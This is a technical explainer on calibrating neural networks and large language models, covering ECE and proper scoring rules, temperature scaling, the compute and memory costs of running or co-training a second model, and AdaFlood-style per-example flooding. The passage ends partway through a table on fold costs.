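# Training very large neural networks to be well calibrated, and the cost of a second model

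## What calibration means and how it is measured

A predictive model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 70% confidence, about seven hundred of them are correct. Weather forecasters have long checked whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance, and the statistician Philip Dawid set out the general requirement in 1982. Machine learning adopted the idea because people and programs act on a model's probabilities. For example, a hospital that passes a scan to a doctor whenever a network's confidence drops below 90% relies on the network being right at least 90% of the time on the other scans.

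Many methods for improving calibration train or run a second model alongside the first. The extra computation hardly matters for a small image classifier, but it may make the method impractical for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The practical questions are how little extra computation is enough to improve calibration, and whether the improvement lasts as models grow.

### Reading a confidence off a model

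The simplest case is a classifier, a model that picks one of $K$ fixed options. The network produces a raw score for each option, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The option with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

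$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ must be right. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses, this is a property of groups of predictions. A single answer at 70% is either right or wrong, and neither outcome refutes the 70%. The property also belongs to a model together with a set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on trivia and badly off on mathematics.

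Calibration is harder to measure for language models because they write free text. The definition used for classifiers still works on multiple-choice questions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" serve as the classifier's output. On an open question, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and no single token probability covers both. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual workarounds: asking the model to state a probability in words, training a separate estimator, or sampling repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree.

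In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling. They drew 50 responses to each question and grouped the ones that gave the same answer. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the 50 responses as the confidence. If 35 responses named Paris, for example, the prediction would be Paris with 70% confidence.

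These measures of confidence can disagree, even for the same model. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models correctly state 70% when asked, but assign quite different token probabilities when they simulate the toss. A claim that a language model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure of confidence the researchers used.

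### Expected calibration error

No finite test contains enough answers at exactly 70.0% confidence to check the definition directly. Researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence instead, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the most common calibration measure in deep learning, is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

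$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Take ten answers and bins of width 0.2, of which the lowest two are empty:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
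| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.24, or 24 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the top one.

Merging the upper two bins puts eight answers in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.825. Six of the eight are right, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap shrinks to 0.075 and the ECE to 0.06. The ECE falls because underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel inside the wider bin, even though the answers and their confidences are unchanged.

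Bins with few answers can also distort the ECE. Five answers at 90% confidence can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.10 in that bin. Because the ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps don't cancel across bins, and they push the ECE upwards. Real evaluations use far more than ten answers, which helps, but researchers still choose the bins themselves. Guo and colleagues used 15, while *SupportCal* (2026), a method for language models, uses ten. ECE can also mislead when the models being compared differ in accuracy.

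### Scores that reward honesty

Another approach scores each prediction separately, without bins. For a yes-or-no event, let $r$ be the reported probability and $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared error $(r-y)^2$. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them.

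Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. To see that he found one, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Its expected Brier score for a report of $r$ is

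$$0.7\,(1-r)^2 + 0.3\,r^2 = (r - 0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. Log loss ranks the three reports in the same order but penalizes overconfidence more harshly. The expected loss is 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, and infinite for 1, because the event fails to happen three times in ten. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the report $r$ and the outcome $y$, the forecaster would do best to exaggerate, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

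Training a neural network on log loss, the usual objective, does not always make it well calibrated. Propriety concerns the expected score over the true distribution, while a network trains on a finite set of examples that it can more or less memorise. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier. Once the network labelled almost every training image correctly, the only way left to reduce the training loss was to push confidence towards 100%. During this phase, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on them rose.

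### Why calibration alone is not enough

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a base-rate forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A sharper forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and rain follows at those rates. Both forecasters have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

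The Brier score, for which lower is better, distinguishes the two forecasters. Always stating a base rate of $q$ scores $q(1-q)$, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, which here is 0.21. The sharper forecaster scores 0.09. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that any classifier can be "calibrated" the same way, by discarding its output and always predicting the overall frequencies.

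Statisticians make the difference explicit by splitting a proper score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by always predicting the base rate, and discrimination is the amount subtracted for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The base-rate forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the sharper one scores 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09.

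In practice, reducing calibration error can make a classifier's predictions worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, rechecked a published comparison in which a form of histogram binning had been the best way to calibrate image classifiers. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, and in the winning version the results need not sum to one. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%, averaged over seven networks. But accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the full Brier score more than doubled. The original comparison had reported only calibration error.

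So a calibration result should be reported with an accuracy figure or a proper score. For methods that only adjust a finished model's probabilities, Berta and colleagues recommend measuring the change in a proper score. Such an adjustment cannot improve discrimination, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration, and any damage to discrimination worsens the score.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap baseline

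The standard adjustment, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. With $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. To choose $T$, a developer runs the finished model once on labelled examples it did not train on and picks the value that minimises log loss.

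Temperature scaling owes its reputation to a paper by Guo and colleagues. The models they tested, image and document classifiers of the mid-2010s, are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper still influences the debate. They found that the networks of their day were overconfident, while a small 1990s-style network was not. Of the corrections they tried, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Finding the best temperature took a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling, a related but far more flexible method with about ten thousand fitted parameters in this case, overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

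Better adjustments now exist. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, Berta and colleagues found that a carefully regularised form of matrix scaling ranked first on average for problems with several classes. It also works on a finished model's probabilities and needs no second network. They did not test language models.

Temperature scaling works the same way on language models whenever the answer is a choice among fixed options. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on two-way questions about latitude. That temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to about 80%.

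The method needs usable probabilities and labelled examples that resemble the questions the model will be given later. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a system whose output is rounded to two decimals, with exactly 1.00 on one option in about three quarters of cases, and no temperature can change those. But where the labels and probabilities are available, a method that trains or runs a second large model has to outperform a single number that takes almost no compute to fit.

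### Base models, post-trained models and the second model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, using log loss. In post-training, they tune the resulting base model into a useful assistant with example answers, with human preferences between answers, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and the score for each one is used to update the model.

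There is good reason to expect pre-training to produce a calibrated model. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Moving some probability away from its top answer on all those questions would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should already have made such a simple improvement, at least where the model can in effect predict its own answer before it starts writing.

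Post-training often has no such pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. Post-training often makes models overconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues saw in many of the post-trained models they tested.

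Training for calibration means changing how a network is trained so that its confidence matches its accuracy, instead of (or before) correcting the confidence afterwards. Some methods change only the loss. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others, and focal loss reduces the weight of examples on which the model is already confident. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) reports that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had a calibration error of 19.76% with ordinary log loss, 11.44% with label smoothing and 9.22% with the strongest focal loss. Both alternatives left much more error than the 1.26% achieved in 2017 by applying a single temperature to a network of the same depth, though the comparison is rough because the training runs differed.

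Other versions bring in an auxiliary model, a second model whose only job is to help calibrate the main one. It can play several roles:

- an ensemble member, whose predictions the developer averages with those of the main model;
- a teacher, whose output probabilities the main model learns to match;
- a held-out copy, which trains on part of the data and supplies predictions for examples it has not seen;
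- a reference, whose probabilities serve as a yardstick for the main model's, as in *SupportCal*, which calibrates post-trained models without labelled answers;
- a small predictor, which estimates whether the main model's answer is right. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use a simple classifier for this, fed with existing uncertainty scores and the main model's record on similar questions, and its running cost is negligible beside that of generating the answer.

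## What a second model costs in compute and memory

An auxiliary model can need almost no compute and memory, or more than the main model. The amount depends on its size, how much text it processes, and whether it is trained. A frozen model only produces outputs, while a co-trained model also updates its own weights as the main model trains.

### Compute: the 6ND and 2ND rules

Let $N$ be the number of parameters (weights) in a model and $D$ the number of tokens it processes. Almost all the arithmetic in a language model comes from multiplying by weights and adding the results. A forward pass, in which the network turns text into predictions, uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes about $2N$ operations per token, or $2ND$ for all $D$ tokens.

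Training adds a backward pass, which computes gradients: how much the loss would change if a given number in the network changed slightly. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation, every layer needs gradients for both its weights and its inputs. That adds $4N$ operations per token, which gives the two rules that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made standard:

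$$\text{training} \approx 6ND, \qquad \text{forward pass only} \approx 2ND$$

Training the main model takes $6ND$ FLOPs. Running a frozen model of equal size on all the training text adds $2ND$, or one third. Co-training a model of equal size adds another $6ND$, which doubles the total. The added compute is proportional to the second model's size, so at a tenth of the main model's size, a frozen model adds about 3% and a co-trained one 10%.

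The rules leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, which requires more compute as the text gets longer. In a standard design, attention takes as much compute as the weights once the text is twelve times as long as the network is wide, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. Attention increases the second model's compute by the same proportion, so the ratio of one third still holds. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which requires one more forward pass, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) notes. Training then takes about $8ND$, and a frozen model adds a quarter instead of a third.

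So far the frozen model comes free of charge. If nobody has trained it yet, its own training belongs on the bill too. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, separate these items for a student model that learns from a teacher. With $N_a$ for the auxiliary model's parameters and $D_a$ for the tokens in its own training, the total is roughly

$$\underbrace{6ND}_{\text{main model}} + \underbrace{2N_aD}_{\text{running the auxiliary}} + \underbrace{6N_aD_a}_{\text{training the auxiliary}}$$

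For two models of equal size and equal training data, the possible bills are:

| Situation | Total compute | Relative to the main model alone |
|---|---|---|
| The auxiliary model's outputs are already on disk | $6ND$ | 1.00 |
| The auxiliary model exists and runs on the training text | $8ND$ | 1.33 |
| The developer trains both models together | $12ND$ | 2.00 |
| The developer trains the auxiliary model first, then runs it frozen | $14ND$ | 2.33 |

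The last row takes the most compute because the auxiliary model reads text twice, once to learn and once to produce outputs for the main model. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of training data, works this way with small models. It trains a model of 85 million parameters, freezes it, and trains another of the same size against it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this adds 19% to the compute for a main model with about a billion parameters. The formula gives the same figure, because each small model is 8.2% of the main model's size and 14/6 of 8.2% is 19%.

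### Memory: 16 bytes per parameter to train, 2 to run

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision. The network calculates with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, while the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, keeps its records in 32 bits for accuracy. *ZeRO* (2019) is the usual source for the resulting byte count with Adam, a widely used optimizer. Each parameter needs:

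- 2 bytes for the weight in 16 bits;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square.

Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB: 140 GB for weights, 140 GB for gradients, 280 GB for master copies of the weights and 560 GB for the optimizer's running averages. A second model needs all 16 bytes per parameter if it is trained alongside the first, but only 2 bytes, for the weights, if it is frozen.

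This count excludes activations, the intermediate results that training keeps in memory for the backward pass. A frozen model can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, so a co-trained model needs more than eight times as much memory as a frozen one.

Developers can split the total over many chips, a technique called sharding. In Mehta's example, eight chips each hold 140 GB instead of a full copy, but they exchange 1.5 times as much data. Together, the chips must still hold the full 1,120 GB, and a second model adds to that total.

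### Why a constant ratio becomes prohibitive

The table applies both rules to three model sizes. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, which Busbridge and colleagues cite as the rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers of models meant for heavy use often train on far more tokens per parameter.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
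|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to train the main model | 128 GB | 1.12 TB | 16 TB |
| Extra memory for a frozen model of equal size | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| Total memory with a co-trained model of equal size | 256 GB | 2.24 TB | 32 TB |
| Training tokens | 160 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Operations to train the main model | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Extra operations for a frozen model of equal size | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
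| Total operations with a co-trained model of equal size | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

The percentages are the same in every column, but the amounts grow with model size. If $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, compute grows as $N^2$, so a model 125 times larger takes about 15,600 times as much compute to train. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, running the frozen model over the training text would take 74 days at 8 billion parameters, 15 years at 70 billion, and about 3,200 years at a trillion. The compute the frozen model uses in the trillion-parameter run would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model 68 times.

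A company that can pay for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can probably find a third more if the benefit is worth it, so a fixed percentage isn't in itself a reason to reject a second model. The more important comparison is with what else the same money would buy, most obviously a larger main model. Because compute grows as $N^2$, doubling the budget buys a model 1.41 times as large, trained on 1.41 times as much text. Instead of co-training two models with 70 billion parameters each, a developer could train one with 99 billion. It would need 1.6 TB of memory for training instead of 2.24 TB, and it would probably also be more accurate, whereas a model that serves only to calibrate another may leave accuracy unchanged.

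Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with plain training, using models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher and used that teacher for only one student, plain training of the student always reached a lower log loss than distillation for the same total compute. Calibration is only one part of log loss, so a method could have a higher log loss than plain training and still improve calibration.

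A peer model, meaning one about as good as the main model, adds only $2ND$ of compute if somebody else has already trained it. The developer of a mid-sized model can often download one, but the best model in the world has no equal outside the company that developed it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model with public weights, put that model three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. A leading developer can either use a weaker model, such as a public one or its own previous release, or train a peer itself, which raises total compute from 1.33 to 2.33 times that of the original training run.

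These figures are for a second model that runs throughout pre-training. If it is needed only in post-training, it uses far less compute because there is much less text. Running a frozen 70-billion-parameter model over 10 billion tokens of post-training text takes 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.2% of the compute used in pre-training. The model still needs 140 GB of memory, however short the training is.

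### Storing the second model's outputs

A frozen model gives the same output every time it reads the same text, so a developer can run it once over the training text, save its probabilities, and remove it from memory before training the main model. The saved output is very large because it contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, each token of text requires 256,000 bytes, and a trillion tokens require 256 petabytes (PB). *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 128 PB for Llama 3, Meta's open model family, which corresponds to one byte per probability.

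The usual remedy is to keep only the largest probabilities, each stored with its token number. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, count 4 bytes for the token number and 2 for the probability, so the top 50 entries take 300 bytes per token of text. Anshumann and colleagues use 17 bits for the token number and 7 for the probability, or 3 bytes per entry, which reduces the total to 150 bytes.

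| Stored outputs | Bytes per token of text | Storage for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 128,000 probabilities, 2 bytes each | 256,000 | 256 PB |
| Top 50 entries, 6 bytes each | 300 | 300 TB |
| Top 50 entries, 3 bytes each | 150 | 150 TB |
| 12 randomly sampled entries, 3 bytes each | 36 | 36 TB |

Discarding the small probabilities can harm calibration, which the second model was supposed to improve. Suppose a teacher gives its top token 50%, and the 50 stored probabilities add up to 80%. If training treats the missing probabilities as zero, the student minimizes its loss by scaling the stored ones up to sum to 100%. It then overconfidently gives the top token 50/80, or 62.5%.

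Anshumann and colleagues measured how truncating the teacher's distribution affects calibration by training a student with 3 billion parameters on the outputs of Llama 3 8B. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the student's next-token predictions was 0.2% with the teacher's full distribution, 1.8% with only the top 50 entries and 4.7% with only the top 12. The same student trained on ordinary text without a teacher had an ECE of 0.3%, lower than with either truncated distribution.

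Another common recipe rescales each model's probabilities for the stored tokens to sum to one, and compares only those. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the resulting loss depends only on the ratios between the stored tokens' probabilities. In their twelve-token example, the loss is zero whether the student puts 20% or 60% of its probability outside the stored set. They also trained a one-billion-parameter student with this loss alone, using the top 256 entries. It ended with 7.8% of its probability outside the stored set, compared with 2.2% for its teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding the ordinary log loss on the text reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%. Here the error is in the opposite direction, with too little confidence in the stored tokens.

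One fix is to add a single entry for all the remaining probability, which takes no storage because it is one minus the sum of the rest. In a smaller experiment by Anshumann and colleagues, this reduced the student's ECE with the top 50 entries from 2.2% to 0.4%, although its log loss remained worse than with the full distribution. Their preferred method draws tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and stores how often each one came up. Unlikely tokens then appear occasionally, and the stored values are right on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the 3-billion-parameter student had an ECE of 0.2%, the same as with the full distribution.

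Another way to keep the full distribution is to store the second model's final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that the last layer turns into all the output probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 303,872 for the full output. Recomputing the last layer during training takes about 1.2 billion operations per token, roughly 8% of a complete forward pass. This method requires the second model's weights, so it doesn't work with a model available only through a company's paid interface.

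Storing the second model's outputs saves compute only when several training runs or repeated passes use them. The second model still has to read the whole text once, which takes $2ND$ of compute, so a developer who trains one model in a single pass over the data saves none. Storage still saves memory in that case, which is why *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) stores the top 100 entries. It also lets the developer run the second model earlier on cheaper machines. The text has to stay the same, including what comes before each token. When Anshumann and colleagues shuffled the documents differently for teacher and student, the student got 90% of the benefit of a live teacher, compared with 96% when the order matched.

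In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored responses, called rollouts, so a second model can't process them in advance. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 had this problem with more than ten teachers, because the student learned from the teachers' probabilities on its own responses. They kept the teachers' weights in central storage and loaded them only when needed. They also saved the teachers' final hidden states instead of their full outputs, and sorted the training examples by teacher so that each chip held at most one teacher's last layer in memory at a time. This removes most of the memory problem, but every teacher still has to run on the new text it is given.

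### Quantization and shared weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a frozen model takes half a byte per parameter instead of two, plus a little for scaling factors. A frozen 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and a trillion-parameter one from 2 TB to about 500 GB. Quantization saves much less memory for a co-trained model, because the optimizer still needs its 32-bit records.

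Storing a second model's weights in fewer bits saves memory but doesn't necessarily save compute. *DeepSeek-V4*'s developers stored most of the weights of their teacher and reference models in 4 bits, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips had the same peak speed for this format as for 8-bit weights. Rounding the weights also changes a model's outputs. The developers let their models adapt to the rounding during training, which isn't possible with a borrowed model that stays frozen. Anyone who uses a quantized model as a standard for confidence should therefore check the calibration of the quantized version, not the original.

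Adapters save memory by letting two models share one copy of a large network. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to the network, whose own weights stay frozen, so the two models differ only in their adapters. For a network of 70 billion parameters and adapters 1% of that size, the shared weights need 140 GB, and each adapter needs 11 GB for training at 16 bytes per parameter. Training two adapted models therefore takes about 162 GB, whereas training all the weights of two such networks takes 2.24 TB. If the auxiliary model is the original network, it needs no extra memory, because switching the adapter off restores it.

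Adapters save much less compute than memory. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) divides the backward pass into $2ND$ for gradients passing through the network and $2N_tD$ for gradients of the $N_t$ weights that training changes. With small adapters the second part is close to zero, but the first remains because gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers. Training therefore takes about $4ND$ instead of $6ND$, a saving of one third. Adapters also need a finished network to attach to, so they cannot replace a second pre-training run. Two models that share 99% of their weights will probably make many of the same mistakes, which limits what we can learn about one from the other.

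### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model uses only the chosen experts' weights, so compute depends on the number of active parameters. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be available, and memory depends on the total number of parameters.

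The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters on every token would have taken 33 times as many. A frozen copy of the model needs less compute per token than an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, but its weights take up 3.2 TB at 16 bits, 23 times as much memory as the smaller model's weights.

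A frozen second model of the same size still adds a third to the training compute and, at 16 bytes per parameter, an eighth to the memory. But memory is more likely to be the obstacle, because these models do so little arithmetic per token for each terabyte of weights. Quantization and loading weights on demand therefore help them most, while running the second model less often doesn't reduce the memory it occupies.

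### Costs paid once, at every training step and at every query

The same second model can be cheap or ruinous depending on when the developer has to pay for it.

| When the developer pays | Examples | Extra compute for a second model of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Training a peer model; storing its outputs for a fixed text | $6ND$ to train, $2ND$ to store outputs |
| At every training step | Running a frozen model on each batch; co-training a copy | $2N$ or $6N$ per training token |
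| At every query | Running a second ensemble member for each answer | $2N$ per token processed |

Developers can spread the compute for a one-off step over several uses. Xu and colleagues divide this compute by the number of training runs it supports, so a peer that takes as much compute to train as the main model adds 100% if it supports one run, but 10% per run if it supports ten. They caution that a change in the data or the model can make old results invalid. Fitting a temperature is also a one-off step, but it takes negligible compute.

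A second model that runs at every training step takes up compute and memory until training ends, and does so again in each new run. Stored outputs can't replace running it when the text is new, as with rollouts. Some reinforcement learning methods already train a second network, called a value model, to predict how well a response will score, so a calibration method that can reuse it needs less additional compute and memory.

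The compute spent on queries grows for as long as the model is in use. Processing a token takes $2N$ operations and training took $6ND$, so the total compute for queries exceeds that for training after $3D$ tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table above, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, which a service handling 20 billion a day reaches in seven months. A second model of equal size doubles the compute for each answer. It also doubles the memory, whereas the same frozen model added only an eighth during training, because a model that only answers questions needs just its 2-byte weights.

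A method can also require a lot of compute at every query without a second model. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by drawing 50 responses to each question, which takes up to fifty times the compute of a single answer. Distillation can move such extra compute into training by teaching one student model to match an ensemble's averaged predictions, so that only the student runs at each query. Whether an ensemble is worth using depends on how it compares with a single larger model that takes as much compute to run.

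## Auxiliary copies of the network during training: AdaFlood and CALM

A developer who needs a second model about as good as the main one can train the same network again. AdaFlood (2023) trains several copies before the main run and uses them to decide how confident the main network should become on each training example. CALM (August 2026) keeps one temporary copy in memory while fine-tuning a language model.

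### Flooding

Once a network has memorised its training labels, it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. Flooding, which Takashi Ishida and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the loss from reaching zero. The developer picks a level $b$, and the network minimises

$$|\mathcal{L} - b| + b$$

instead of the ordinary average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each batch of examples. As long as $\mathcal{L}$ is above $b$, the formula equals $\mathcal{L}$ and training proceeds as usual. Once $\mathcal{L}$ falls below $b$, the formula equals $2b - \mathcal{L}$, so the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss. The loss ends up hovering around $b$.

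The average loss can equal $b$ while the individual losses are far from it. With $b = 0.1$, nine losses of zero and one of 1.0 satisfy the formula as well as ten losses of 0.1. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *iFlood* that flooding was unstable, and applied the formula to each example separately. With log loss, a loss of $b$ means the network gives the training label a probability of $e^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.03, the target is therefore 97% confidence on every training image, including blurred and mislabeled ones.

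Neither version adds computation to a training run, though the developer has to search for a good $b$. The same is true of a smoother variant in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible* (2023), which matches flooding's accuracy.

### A separate target for every example

Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, replaced the constant $b$ with a separate level $\theta_i$ for each example:

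$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdaFlood}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(|\ell_i - \theta_i| + \theta_i\bigr)$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\ell_i$ is the main network's loss on example $i$. The level comes from an auxiliary network that did not train on that example. If the auxiliary network gives the labelled answer a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\theta_i = -\log\bigl((1-\gamma)\,p_i + \gamma\bigr).$$

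The developer tunes $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the main network follows the auxiliary one. At $\gamma = 1$, every flood level is zero, so there is no flooding. At $\gamma = 0$, an auxiliary network that is badly wrong about an example would push the main network to be just as wrong.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1. For a clear photograph of a cat, the auxiliary network might give the label a probability of 98%, which makes the main network's target 98.2%. For a horse that looks like a cow, the auxiliary network might give 30%, which makes the target 37%. For an image with the wrong label, it might give 2%, which makes the target 11.8%. AdaFlood therefore trains the main network to give each label about the same probability as a similar network that has never seen the example, which is a sensible estimate of how confident the main network should be about new images.

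The auxiliary network must not have trained on the example, or its loss will be a poor measure of how hard the example is. Bae and colleagues showed this with artificial data that included some wrong labels. A small network trained on the data learned the wrong labels too, and its loss fell close to zero on every kind of example. When they instead trained the network on a second sample from the same source, its loss on the mislabelled examples in the first sample stayed visibly higher.

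They also prove a result for an idealised case. Let $L^*$ be the training loss of the best possible model, which gives ambiguous examples intermediate probabilities. A network that has memorised every label has an ordinary loss of zero, so ordinary training favours it over the best model. If each flood level $\theta_i$ equals the best model's loss on that example, the memorising network has an AdaFlood loss of $2L^*$ and the best model has only $L^*$. The best model still has the lower loss if the levels are twice as high as they should be. The two tie if the levels are half as high as they should be, and the memorising network has the lower loss if the levels are lower than that.

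### The algorithm, fold by fold

Take a training set of 50,000 images and five folds, the number that Bae and colleagues typically used for small networks.

1. Split the images at random into five folds of 10,000.
2. Train an auxiliary network on folds 2 to 5. Run it on fold 1 and store $\theta_i$ for those 10,000 images.
3. Train a second auxiliary network on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and use it to set the levels for fold 2. Continue until every image has a level.
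4. Discard the auxiliary networks and train the main network on all 50,000 images with the stored levels.

The main run needs no second model in memory and almost no storage. For text, each token would need one 2-byte number, or 2 terabytes for a trillion tokens, compared with 256 petabytes for a teacher's full output probabilities. The levels also stay valid when the developer retrains the main network with different settings.

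The auxiliary networks need to perform about as well as the main one, because a weaker network has a higher loss on unseen examples. A main network with enough capacity can match its targets almost exactly, so levels from a weak auxiliary network would make it underconfident. Raising $\gamma$ lowers all the levels but doesn't correct a weak network's errors about which examples are hard.

With two folds, each auxiliary network sees only half the data and may be much worse than the main network. More folds solve this at a price. Let $C$ be the compute for one full training run. Each of the $n$ auxiliary networks trains on a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the data for the same number of passes, so together they take

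$$n \times \frac{n-1}{n} \times C = (n-1)\,C.$$

| Folds | Data each auxiliary network sees | Extra full training runs | Extra operations for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
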